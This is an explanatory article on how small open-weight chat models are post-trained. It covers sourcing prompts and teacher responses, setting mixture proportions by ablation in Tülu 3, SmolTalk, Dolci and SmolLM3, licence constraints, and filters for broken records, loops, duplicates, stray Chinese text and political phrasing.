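# Data Filtering and Supervised Fine-Tuning Recipes for Small Open-Weight Chat Models

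## What a small open-weight chat model is and how one is made

A small open-weight chat model is a language model whose parameters anyone can download and which its makers have trained to hold a conversation. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a small model usually has between 0.1 and 9 billion of them. That is few enough to run on a laptop or a phone. *Introducing LFM3* (Liquid AI, 2026) gives the size of the company's 1.7-billion-parameter text model as about one gigabyte when each weight takes up four bits. Developers build such models into devices and offline tools. Researchers like them because they can afford to train the same model many times and see what changes.

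Makers of chat models start with a base model, a language model trained only to continue text, and then use a series of shorter training stages to teach it to answer users.

### From continuing text to answering

A base model reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the string and repeats. Suppose a user types: "My train leaves at 14:50 and the walk to the station takes 25 minutes. When should I leave if I want ten minutes to spare?" The base model may continue with the right answer, with a second word problem, because school worksheets often list such questions one after another, or with a forum reply asking which station. All three are plausible continuations of the text. The model may well be able to do the sum, but it has not been trained to continue with an assistant's reply or to stop where that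 reply should end.

The contrast was sharper a few years ago. Developers now add instructions and answers to the base model's training data. Hugging Face reports in *SmolLM3* (2025) that it added instruction and reasoning datasets in the last part of pretraining its 3-billion-parameter model. A recent base model will therefore often answer the question about the train, but it lacks a steady role and may then invent the user's next question and answer that too.

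Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model the assistant's role. It is further training on example conversations, in which the model learns to predict the assistant's words. Each example has a system message (standing instructions for the whole conversation), a prompt and a response (the assistant's answer). In a typical example, invented here, the system message is "You are a helpful assistant. Keep your answers short." The prompt is the question about the train, and the response is "Leave at 14:15. You will reach the station at 14:40, ten minutes before your train." A chat template, a fixed format with markers for each role, turns the three parts into one string of tokens. The model learns to stop from the marker that closes the response.

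A preference pair has one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the same prompt, the chosen response could be the one above, and the rejected one could be "Leave at 14:25, which gives you plenty of time for the walk." The rejected response is fluent and friendly, but a user who followed it would reach the platform at 14:50, just as the train leaves. SFT on the chosen response alone doesn't show the model that this mistake is one to avoid.

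A person, a program that checks the arithmetic, or an LLM judge (a language model used to score or compare texts) can decide which response is better. For part of SmolLM3's data, Hugging Face instead labeled responses by which model wrote them. It marked those from Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, as chosen and those from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. This takes little effort and is presumably right most of the time, but it mislabels any pair in which the smaller model did better.

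### The stages in order

Pretraining turns a model with random weights into a base model by training it on trillions of tokens of text. Hugging Face pretrained SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens, changing the mixture (the datasets in a training run and the share of each) as training progressed. Web text fell from 85% to 63%, while code rose from 12% to 24% and mathematics from 3% to 13%.

Mid-training trains the base model on a large amount of targeted data, such as reasoning traces, to give it a new general ability. The resulting model still has no settled manner of conversation. SmolLM3 was trained on 100 billion tokens to lengthen the text it can handle at once, then made four passes through 35 billion tokens of mostly written-out reasoning. The boundary between pretraining and mid-training is loose. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, describes its family of 7- and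 32-billion-parameter models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The paper counts mid-training as the second of three phases of pretraining and puts the long-text phase last.

SFT trains the mid-trained model on example conversations so that it learns to answer. SmolLM3's SFT set had 1.8 billion tokens from 22 datasets, and training made four passes over it. Loss masking excluded the user's turns and tool results from the training loss, so the model never trained to imitate them. Hugging Face also used packing, which joins several short examples into one training sequence, to avoid wasting computation on padding.

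Preference tuning trains the SFT model on preference pairs to make it more likely to produce the chosen kind of response. The usual method for small models is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model to score responses. Ai2 used DPO for Olmo 3, and Hugging Face used a variant that it found more stable.

Some makers add reinforcement learning, which uses prompts without responses. The model generates the responses, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the well-graded ones more likely. Olmo 3's training ends with this stage, using prompts from mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Responses generated by the model being trained are called on-policy data. SmolLM3's preference pairs are off-policy because the two Qwen models generated the responses.

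The order of the stages is a convention, and makers depart from it. Hugging Face found that SmolLM3 had become worse at long texts after preference tuning, and traced this to the reasoning mid-training. It fixed the problem without more training by averaging the weights of the preference-tuned model (90%) with those of a mid-training checkpoint (10%) that was still good at long texts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Ai2 also offers a path that goes straight from the Olmo 3 base model to reinforcement learning.

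*MiniCPM5 2B*, a more recent model from September 2026 by the Chinese developer group OpenBMB, has no preference-pair stage. Its model card lists three steps after mid-training. The first is SFT. Reinforcement learning then produces 16 expert models, each for a domain such as mathematics, code or writing. Finally, the release model writes responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the experts. OpenBMB reports that the last two steps together add about 11 points on average on reasoning and general tests, and 7 on agent tasks, but gives no figure for either step alone.

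### What is different about small models

A small model has little capacity to spare, and this shows first in what it knows. MiniCPM5-2B averages 53.9 on the 34 tests that OpenBMB chose, ahead of the larger Qwen3.5-4B at 51.1. It is far ahead on competition mathematics (86.5 against 78.8 on AIME 2025). But the larger model scores higher on all five tests of general knowledge, with a 12-point lead on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions. The average hides this weakness because only five of the 34 tests measure knowledge. The models come from different makers, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect if post-training can improve a skill in 2 billion parameters more easily than it can make room for facts.

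The responses in SFT data usually come from a stronger model, called the teacher. For example, when Hugging Face found too few reasoning traces for everyday conversation and for languages other than English, it gave existing prompts to Qwen3-32B and trained on the responses. A good teacher can produce many good examples, but the model trained on them also picks up the teacher's mistakes and mannerisms, so much of the filtering of SFT data is quality control on another model's output.

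Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining SmolLM3 took 384 GPUs (the processors used for training) 24 days, or about 221,000 GPU-hours. SFT covered roughly 8 billion tokens, compared with 11.2 trillion in pretraining. At the same speed per token, SFT would take about 160 GPU-hours, less than a day on one eight-GPU machine. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, needs less memory than full fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning runs are this small, a laboratory can run dozens of ablations, which are pairs of training runs that differ in one choice to measure its effect. Hugging Face used a long series of them to choose SmolLM3's balance of reasoning and non-reasoning data.

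This may not last. OpenBMB used 400 billion tokens for the SFT of MiniCPM5-2B, about fifty times the number used in SmolLM3's SFT. By the same arithmetic, one such run takes several thousand GPU-hours, and few groups will repeat one to test whether a filter helped. It is far from clear that a result from a small SFT run carries over to one that long.

### A short history

In March 2023 a Stanford group released Alpaca, made by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The project cost a few hundred dollars and set the pattern of training a small model on a larger model's output. In October 2023 Hugging Face released Zephyr, made by training the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model on synthetic dialogues and then running DPO on pairs ranked by GPT-4, with no human labelling. Ai2's Tülu 3 added reinforcement learning with checkable answers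 in November 2024, and Ai2 published the data and code for every stage of post-training. Ai2 could also apply these to its own fully open base model, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) notes that the chat versions of Olmo 2 follow the Tülu recipes. Hugging Face meanwhile released smaller models with SmolLM2, whose chat versions start at 135 million parameters. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) singles out SmolLM2 for its very large token budgets relative to its size. SmolLM3 followed in July 2025 and Olmo 3 in November 2025, both with documentation covering the process from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model.

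### Small open models in late 2026

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents the newest suite, five base models for research that share one recipe. It includes no finished chat model. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single eight-GPU machine. The largest scores 56.5 on Ai2's tests for base models, close to the 56.7 of SmolLM3's base model, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. The suite is now the obvious choice for post-training experiments that need a known starting point.

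| Model | Maker and date | Parameters | Weights on offer | Disclosed about training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro | Ai2, November 2026 | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | Base models, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints | Data, code and evaluation results |
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI, October 2026 | 1.7B | Base and post-trained | Architecture; 22 trillion pretraining tokens |
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB, September 2026 | 2.5B | Base, mid-trained, SFT and final | Datasets for pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning; order of stages |

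OpenBMB compares MiniCPM5-2B with Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4, IBM's Granite 4.2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, all in versions of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. These make a fair list of the other small models in wide use. NVIDIA has since released Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. The software company Unsloth tags its converted copy, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-E4B-GGUF*, with NVIDIA's collections of pretraining and post-training data. Alibaba began releasing its next generation on 4 December 2026 with the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as a model for local deployment. It uses only 3 billion parameters per token but has 35 billion in total, too many to count as small here. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) that Alibaba has promised small and medium sizes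 too.

### Open weights and open data

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models into three groups by how much their makers release. Users can reach closed-weight models only through the maker's service, but they can download the parameters of open-weight models. Makers of open-source models also share the training data and code. Ai2 calls this last group "fully open" and classifies Qwen and Gemma models as open-weight.

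MiniCPM5-2B falls somewhere between the second and third kinds. OpenBMB publishes the datasets, but the model card gives neither their shares in the mixture nor the training settings. On the download page, the user Alice39s pointed out in *Tech report link incorrectly points to CPM-4 / 链接错误* that the linked technical report describes an older model. The reply was that MiniCPM5 has no separate report and largely follows the older recipe, with some changes to the data and to post-training.

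With only the weights, an outsider can run a model, fine-tune it and compare the results, but cannot answer questions about the original data. Decontamination (removing training examples that overlap with evaluation questions) and training data attribution (estimating how much each example contributed to a given behaviour) both require the training examples. Not having the data also makes fine-tuning experiments harder to interpret. If a base model was already trained on an unknown quantity of instructions and reasoning traces, an experiment that deletes some examples from the SFT set measures only the deletion's effect on top of that earlier training. A null result could mean that the examples never mattered, or that the base model had already been trained on thousands like them.

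Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from the few projects that release weights, data and recipe together, mainly those of Ai2 and Hugging Face. Even these projects can depend on less open models. Qwen3-32B generated part of SmolLM3's training data, and Alibaba has released that model's weights but not its training data. The responses are public, but nobody outside Alibaba can trace their patterns to the data Qwen3-32B was trained on.

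## Collecting prompts and responses and setting their proportions

The prompts in an SFT set determine which skills the data can teach, and skills they leave out tend to be missing from the finished model. Hugging Face fine-tuned an early SmolLM on WebInstruct, a dataset that seemed excellent but was heavily weighted towards science. *The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025) reports that the model responded to "How are you?" with equations. The developers then made Everyday Conversations, a small set of ordinary chat, which proved very important for models of this size.

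### Prompts from people

The simplest way to collect prompts and responses is to have people write them. In spring 2023, the software company Databricks asked its employees to write Dolly, a set of about 15,000 prompts with responses. Volunteers wrote OpenAssistant, a set of multi-turn conversations, that same spring. Hugging Face later paid skilled annotators to write No Robots, a set of 10,000 examples.

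Human-written data raises few legal questions, but it is expensive. It is also a little artificial, because an employee told to write a "brainstorming" prompt writes what they think one should look like. Large mixtures now contain little of it. The SFT mixture of Tülu 3, Ai2's 2024 recipe, has 939,344 examples, of which OpenAssistant and No Robots together supply less than 2%.

Logs of real use are cheaper to collect. WildChat gathered about a million conversations by offering the public free access to OpenAI's chat models in exchange for permission to publish the logs. They show what people actually type, including pasted homework, half sentences, and requests for pictures that a text model cannot draw. Before using WildChat for Olmo 3, Ai2 removed or reduced the number of image requests and bare greetings, and judged from manual testing that the model behaved better as a result.

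Ai2 measured WildChat's contribution while building Tülu 3 by training an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the WildChat conversations. Leaving them out lowered the average over twelve tests only from 60.1 to 58.9. The score on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares responses to open-ended prompts, fell much further, from 12.4 to 7.5. Training on real prompts seems to improve how a model responds to people more than it improves any particular skill.

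ShareGPT, an older collection, consists of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online without agreeing to their use in training. Ai2 therefore left it out of Tülu 3 and used WildChat instead.

### Prompts from models

Self-Instruct, a method from late 2022, generates a large set of prompts from a small one. The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand. At each step, a program drew eight tasks from the pool, showed them to GPT-3 as a numbered list and let the model continue the list. The program discarded any new task whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool and added the rest. This produced about 52,000 instructions. Stanford's Alpaca, released in March 2023, was trained on data from a cheaper version of the same procedure.

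The examples steer the model towards writing similar prompts. Persona prompting adds variety by having a program pick a short description of a person at random and ask the model for a prompt that fits. To give two invented examples, "a beekeeper with forty hives" might yield a word problem about sugar syrup, and "a night-shift nurse" one about drip rates. For Tülu 3, Ai2 used about 250,000 such descriptions to generate roughly 220,000 mathematics problems, 35,000 Python exercises and 30,000 prompts with precise instructions, such as to write exactly three paragraphs.

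When Ai2 removed the persona data, the score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, dropped from 72.8 to 53.6. Some of the gain from this data must come from training on the kinds of constraint being tested, because Ai2 built the precise-instruction prompts around the same 25 types that IFEval uses.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate prompts and responses without seed tasks or personas. Normally, a program inserts the user's message between two markers in the chat template, and the model writes what follows the second. Xu and colleagues gave a finished chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the model still predicts text, it wrote what usually comes next, a user's question. When it produced the token that ends the turn, the program stopped it, put the question into the complete template and had the same model write the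 response. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so repeating the procedure yields a different question each time.

Surprisingly, this works even on models whose makers masked the loss on the user's turns. Xu and colleagues suspect that these models retain an implicit memory of what users' instructions look like, but they leave the question open.

On four GPUs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote three million prompts in about an hour and a half, then took 50 hours to write the responses. A system message can steer the subject of the prompts. For example, one that describes a mathematics tutor produces mathematics questions. For a second turn, the program appends another user marker after the first response. The 8-billion-parameter model sometimes failed to write as the user at this point, so Xu and colleagues added a system message instructing it to do so.

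They fine-tuned the Llama-3-8B base model on the result and compared it with models trained on seven kinds of public data, including WildChat and ShareGPT. The Magpie model did best on tests scored by an LLM judge, and it beat Meta's official chat version on AlpacaEval 2. In Ai2's measurements for Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter Magpie model scored 49.0 on AlpacaEval 2, well ahead of the final Tülu 3 model at 34.5. But it scored only 5.1 against 43.7 on MATH, a test of competition problems, and 38.8 against 82.4 on IFEval. More than half of the prompts in the Magpie set that Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote ask for information, which probably explains the weakness in mathematics. Magpie is a good way to get everyday questions in bulk, but a mixture built on it needs other sources for other kinds of prompts.

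### From prompts to responses

Some prompts already come with a response. For Tülu 3, Ai2 generally kept a response if a person or a leading model had written it, and otherwise had GPT-4o write a new one. Responses also go out of date, so a year later Ai2 replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

Reasoning data must include the teacher's written-out reasoning as well as its final response. Several providers of closed models hide that reasoning, so most open reasoning datasets rely on DeepSeek-R1 or on Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B.

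Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested whether the strongest of these models is the best teacher in *OpenThoughts*, the largest public study of how to build reasoning data, with more than 1,000 ablations. In each run, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and scored it on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They tested one step of building the data at a time and kept the best choice for the steps that followed. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher until the step that compared teachers.

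The first experiments compared sources of questions. Models trained on the best and worst of 27 sources of coding questions differed by 17 points on the overall average. Whether a person or a model had written the questions mattered much less. Training on the best model-written source of mathematics questions gave a score of 58.8 on the mathematics tests, compared with 58.5 for the best human-written source.

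Combining many sources lowered the average score. With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, the two best code sources together averaged 41.3, four sources averaged 38.6 and sixteen averaged 36.4. Each added source ranked lower than the ones before it and, because the total was fixed, displaced better questions. This doesn't show that diversity is unhelpful in general, because all sixteen sources taught coding and the tests covered only mathematics, code and science. A chat model also has to hold a conversation, decline some requests and follow precise instructions, which coding questions won't teach it.

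Selecting questions by difficulty improved results. For code, the best filter used GPT-4o-mini to rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, keeping the questions that drew the longest responses from a model worked better. In mathematics and code, these filters beat random selection by about four to six points on average.

Filtering the responses did not help Guha and colleagues, so they dropped the step. They generated 63,200 responses, applied a filter and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. In mathematics, a model trained on responses that a GPT model had checked scored 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random half and 41.9 for all 63,200. The averages don't show why. Perhaps a long reasoning trace that ends in a wrong result still contains plenty worth imitating, or perhaps checking removes the hardest questions, on which the teacher fails most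 often.

In another experiment, the teacher generated several responses to each question. With sixteen responses per question and a fixed total number of examples, the dataset had only about 2,000 different questions, yet the model trained on it scored about as well as models trained on many more. This makes a dataset much easier to enlarge, because the teacher can keep generating responses after good new questions run out.

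The teacher comparison produced the oddest result:

| Teacher | Average when teaching code questions | Average when teaching mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a stronger model than QwQ-32B, beating it by 9 points on CodeElo, a coding test, and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of hard science and mathematics questions, but it was the worse teacher on average. Benchmark scores measure whether the teacher reaches the solution, not whether a 7-billion-parameter student can follow its steps. Students trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics responses did better in mathematics than DeepSeek-R1's students but worse on the coding tests, scoring 10.9 against 14.9. It is worth trying two or three teachers on a few thousand prompts before paying for a million responses.

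The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, all with responses from QwQ-32B. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on it to produce OpenThinker3-7B, which scored 53% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of that size.

A teacher model can improve a student only up to a point. When Ai2 fine-tuned its Olmo 3 reasoning model further on traces from Qwen3-32B, the model got worse. Along with skills, a student also picks up traits that nobody intended to pass on, which a later section discusses.

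### Licence terms on a teacher's output

A teacher model's output comes with conditions on its use, and closed models have the strictest. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar clauses. Open-weight models can have conditions too. Meta's licence for Llama 3 barred the use of its output to improve any model outside the Llama family. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B requires a notice such as "Built with Qwen" in the documentation. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B have the permissive MIT and Apache licences, which is a large part of their appeal as teachers.

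Conditions on use accumulate when people merge datasets. Llama 3 models generated Magpie's first two datasets, so the restrictive version of Meta's licence applied to them even though no person wrote any of the text. For Tülu 3, Ai2 traced the origins of each dataset's parts by hand and removed a portion of UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, because that portion contained ShareGPT prompts. For Olmo 3, Ai2 filtered out examples with non-commercial or unclear licences.

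Part of the Olmo 3 data comes from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so OpenAI's terms on competing models are still relevant to a company that builds on it. It is unsettled how far such terms bind someone who downloads a public dataset but never accepted them. A developer who wants to avoid the question can use only human-written responses and responses from teacher models with permissive licences, though this somewhat reduces coverage.

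### Tülu 3 and SmolTalk compared

The two best-known open mixtures from 2024 are about the same size but have quite different contents. Hugging Face made SmolTalk, which has about 1.04 million examples, for SmolLM2. It contains three-turn conversations generated with an improved version of Magpie; editing, summarizing and constrained-writing tasks generated with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct; and mathematics, code and long documents. For *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label every example in both mixtures.

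In Tülu 3, 95% of examples are single-turn, meaning one prompt and one response, while 70% of SmolTalk's examples have several turns. Mathematics makes up 36% of Tülu 3 and 23% of SmolTalk, and code makes up 15% and 13%. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together make up about 10% of Tülu 3 and 30% of SmolTalk. A model assigned the labels, so they may contain errors, but adding up the sources in Ai2's own list gives the same shares of mathematics and code for Tülu 3.

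Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on each mixture with identical settings, and the average scores were similar even though the mixtures are so different. Over 14 tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.4 after SmolTalk and 50.3 after Tülu 3, and SmolLM2-1.7B averaged 35.5 and 35.2. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, the larger model scored 58.5 after Tülu 3 and 54.5 after SmolTalk, while the smaller one solved three of the 164 problems (1.83%) after either mixture.

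The near tie reflects the choice of tests as much as the data, because none of the 14 tests measures multi-turn conversation, SmolTalk's main feature. Djuhera and colleagues also built a smaller mixture, TuluTalk, from the best-rated parts of both datasets.

### The Dolci mixtures

Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before responding, and an Instruct version, which responds directly. Ai2 made an SFT mixture for each and named them Dolci. Grouping the published counts by subject shows how far they have moved from Tülu 3:

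| | Tülu 3 | Dolci Think (7B) | Dolci Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| Mathematics | 36% | 38% | 13% |
| Code | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Science | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Logic puzzles and checkable reasoning | – | – | 22% |
| Tool use | – | – | 11% |
| Safety | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Multilingual | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Other | 10% | under 1% | 4% |
| Examples | 939,344 | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 |

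Dolci Think takes a third of its examples from the mathematics part of OpenThoughts, keeping the sixteen responses per question, so these 753,000 examples cover only about 50,000 questions. Many of the traces were cut off at 16,000 tokens. Ai2 regenerated those with QwQ-32B and a 32,000-token limit, then discarded any that were still unfinished. QwQ-32B also wrote the code and precise-instruction responses, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chat and safety responses. Ai2 tested the new Python responses and kept only the correct ones, although OpenThoughts had found no clear benefit from filtering for correctness.

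Dolci Instruct contains no reasoning traces. When Ai2 reused examples that had them, it removed the traces and kept the final response. The mixture has about 302,000 WildChat prompts, three times as many as Tülu 3. The tool-use data are new. About 200,000 examples are simulations in which a GPT model wrote the user's request, the function calls and their results. Together they cover some 42,600 different functions. Another 29,000 examples come from agents that searched the web or the scientific literature with real tools. There are fewer of these because they are hard to produce in bulk, but they more often require several steps for one request.

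The mixture was still in use a year later. *The Value of Not Knowing* (November 2026) includes experiments with a chat model made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on Dolci Instruct, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Shares by example and by token

All the percentages so far count examples. A model trains on tokens, and the two counts can differ enormously. The first trial mixture for SmolLM3, which Hugging Face published in full, makes a good worked example:

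| Dataset | Reasoning | Examples | Share of examples | Tokens (millions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Conversations | off | 2,260 | 2.3% | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| SystemChats | off | 33,997 | 35.2% | 21.5 | 28.2% |
| Tülu 3 precise instructions | off | 29,970 | 31.0% | 13.3 | 17.5% |
| Everyday Conversations, Qwen3-32B | on | 2,057 | 2.1% | 3.1 | 4.1% |
| SystemChats, Qwen3-32B | on | 27,436 | 28.4% | 29.4 | 38.6% |
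| s1k-1.1 | on | 835 | 0.9% | 8.2 | 10.8% |

The last row is a small set of hard problems with very long reasoning traces. It makes up 0.9% of the examples (835 of 96,555) but 10.8% of the tokens (8.2 million of 76.1 million), because its examples average about 9,800 tokens each, compared with 444 for precise-instruction examples. Across the whole mixture, examples with reasoning make up 31% of the examples and 53% of the tokens.

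Training code commonly averages the loss over tokens, so the 835 problems in s1k-1.1 have roughly a tenth of the total influence on training. To limit them to 5% of the tokens, a developer would keep about 365 of them, or 3.6 million tokens, alongside the 67.9 million in the other datasets. A developer who looked only at the number of examples would see that s1k-1.1 made up less than 1% of the mixture and would leave it alone or even double it. Hugging Face advises balancing a mixture by tokens for this reason.

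### Setting the proportions by ablation

Ai2 used a standard experiment to decide what to put into Dolci. It added up to 100,000 examples from one category to a base mixture of 100,000, trained a model on the result, and compared it with a model trained on the base mixture alone. It used older Olmo 2 models to save computation.

For the Think mixture, adding persona prompts with precise instructions raised the average score from 39.2 to 45.9, mostly because IFEval rose from 35.7 to 70.4, but the coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding WildChat and OpenAssistant raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5 and also lowered the coding score. In the Instruct experiments, extra mathematics data raised the MATH score from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered IFEval by almost eight points.

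Nearly every dataset raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others. For Dolci Think, Ai2 included at least part of every dataset it tested. It also kept safety data in Dolci Instruct, although adding the data had lowered the average score from 29.0 to 27.0. Average scores aren't enough to decide what to include, because they depend on how many tests of each kind a laboratory runs.

Adding 100,000 examples to 100,000 also doubles the amount of training, so a gain may come partly from the extra volume. OpenThoughts avoided this by fixing the total, but then adding some examples means removing others. Neither design gives much guidance on the exact share a dataset should have. Even after their thousand runs, Guha and colleagues took the final split of 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples from their previous dataset, because it had worked well there.

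### Reasoning on and off in one model

SmolLM3 answers both with and without reasoning, which Olmo 3 splits between two versions. The user switches reasoning on or off with a flag in the system message, so Hugging Face also had to choose the proportion of the two kinds of training data. After ablations, it settled on SmolTalk2, a mixture of 1.8 billion tokens, with 1 billion from 12 datasets without reasoning traces and 0.8 billion from 10 datasets with them. Reasoning data makes up 44% of the tokens, but it would be only about a quarter of the examples if each kind had the same average length as in the trial mixture.

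Hugging Face used the trial mixture to train the SmolLM3 base model three times, once on the data without reasoning, once on the data with reasoning, and once on both. It then tested each mode separately. Adding the other mode's data hardly changed most scores, though it improved those on the coding test LiveCodeBench and on IFEval. Hugging Face calls this separation between the modes a "split brain". It lets developers tune each half of the mixture more or less on its own and then combine the halves.

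Reasoning data can still help a model that responds directly. These runs were tiny, with one pass over at most 76 million tokens. When Hugging Face started from a model that had gone through mid-training on a large body of reasoning traces, scores on the reasoning tests rose by 4 to 6 points even with reasoning switched off. When Ai2 trained an Olmo 3 Instruct model starting from the Think version's SFT model, its average was 47.8, compared with 44.5 without that stage, and its responses stayed short. Reasoning training seems to carry over when there is a lot of it and it comes first, but mixing a little into a short SFT run does not have the same effect.

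The trial model could reason in the first turn of a conversation but usually failed to when the user switched reasoning on in a later turn, which was a worse problem than its scores showed. Hugging Face measured this by randomly inserting the on and off flags into multi-turn prompts and checking whether the model left its reasoning block empty when reasoning was on.

The training mixture largely explains the failure. In two of the three reasoning datasets, every conversation is a single exchange. Only the 2,057 Everyday Conversations have more than one, and they make up 7% of the reasoning examples. The mixture did include thousands of later turns, but almost all of them had reasoning off.

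No existing dataset filled the gap, so Hugging Face built IFThink. The team took single prompts from Tülu 3's precise-instruction data and had Qwen3-32B write further checkable instructions for a second and a third turn, then a reasoning trace and a response for each turn. With IFThink in the mixture, the model switched modes far more reliably in later turns.

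## Finding faulty records and deleting or repairing them

Any large mixture includes examples that teach the wrong thing, such as a response that breaks off in the middle, a program that doesn't run, or an assistant that introduces itself as ChatGPT. Developers delete or repair these in a cleaning pass, mostly with short scripts. Ai2 ran six kinds of filter on the Olmo 3 data, and on most datasets each one removed no more than 1% of the examples. Larger losses are worth checking, because they mean that either the source is bad or the filter is faulty.

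| Dataset | Examples before | Broken format | Domain check | Chinese text | Examples after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, newer part | 74,997 | 1.5% | 48.1% | 1.2% | 36,417 |
| WildChat, part used in Tülu 3 | 57,407 | 1.6% | 14.6% | 1.1% | 45,917 |
| OpenThoughts, regenerated | 1,200,000 | 3.2% | – | 0.04% | 1,160,972 |
| Precise instructions, QwQ-32B | 286,003 | – | – | 1.2% | 135,851 |
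| OpenAssistant | 7,094 | 0.1% | – | 3.9% | 6,800 |
| Aya (multilingual) | 98,863 | 0.2% | – | 5.6% | 98,598 |

The domain check differs by dataset. For WildChat, it deletes conversations marked unsafe in the dataset's own metadata, and this alone removed almost half of the newer part.

### Broken records and loops

The format filter deletes empty responses and reasoning traces that have a start marker but no end marker. These traces usually hit the teacher's length limit. The chat template still closes the assistant's turn after them, so a model trained on many of them would learn to stop before it finishes reasoning.

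Conversations that use tools can be faulty in more ways. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a check for examples that call a tool without defining it. Ai2 deleted simulated conversations in which the assistant called a function that wasn't on the list it was given.

Reasoning models also get stuck repeating a sentence dozens of times before they recover. Ai2 found this in about 0.1% of QwQ-32B's responses. Some of these ended in a correct answer, so checking the answer would not have caught them. Ai2's filter detects sentences or paragraphs that occur at least ten times and phrases that occur at least fifty times. NVIDIA counts repeated word sequences within a sliding window and over the whole trace, and considers them a strong sign of poor reasoning.

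### Duplicates

To remove exact duplicates, a program converts each record to lowercase, strips spaces and punctuation, computes a hash (a short value that is the same for identical texts) and keeps one record per hash.

Finding near duplicates requires a measure of similarity, usually the Jaccard index. To compute it, a program splits both texts into short overlapping word sequences, then divides the number of sequences that occur in both texts by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair among a million records would take too long, so MinHash estimates the index from a short signature of each record and compares only records whose signatures partly match.

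Removing near-duplicates by word overlap can delete short prompts that ask for different things. "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon" each contain six pairs of neighbouring words. They share five of the seven distinct pairs, so their Jaccard index is 5/7, or 0.71. A program with a threshold of 0.7 would delete one of them, although they ask for different poems. Between two long texts, the same index would probably mean that one is an edited copy of the other.

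The developer also has to decide when two records count as duplicates. Dolci Think has up to sixteen different responses to each OpenThoughts mathematics question, and a program that kept one example per prompt would delete more than nine tenths of these examples.

Some prompts repeat the same content in different words. While preparing chat prompts for reinforcement learning, Ai2 noticed that four characters from one video game appeared 4,560 times in a set of 57,819 samples. A group of WildChat users had evidently kept repeating the same role-play. Ai2 capped every character at ten examples.

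### Wrong language and borrowed identity

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switch to Chinese while reasoning in English. Ai2 deletes any response in which at least 5% of the characters fall within the Unicode range for common Chinese characters. This rule is crude and can delete correct responses. If a user asks how to write "tea" in Chinese, the answer "茶 (chá)" is deleted because one of its seven characters, or 14%, is Chinese. Japanese uses many of the same characters, which may explain some of the 5.6% of examples that the filter flagged in the multilingual Aya set. The final count for Aya is only 0.3% lower than the original, so Ai2 presumably kept most of those examples.

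Teacher models also pass on political phrasing. NVIDIA's audits found traces aligned with a particular state or party, and the company now deletes text that matches patterns such as "our nation" or "our values". Ai2 has a similar filter. These patterns will also match some speeches that users asked the model to draft, but losing a few does little harm in a set of 18 million samples.

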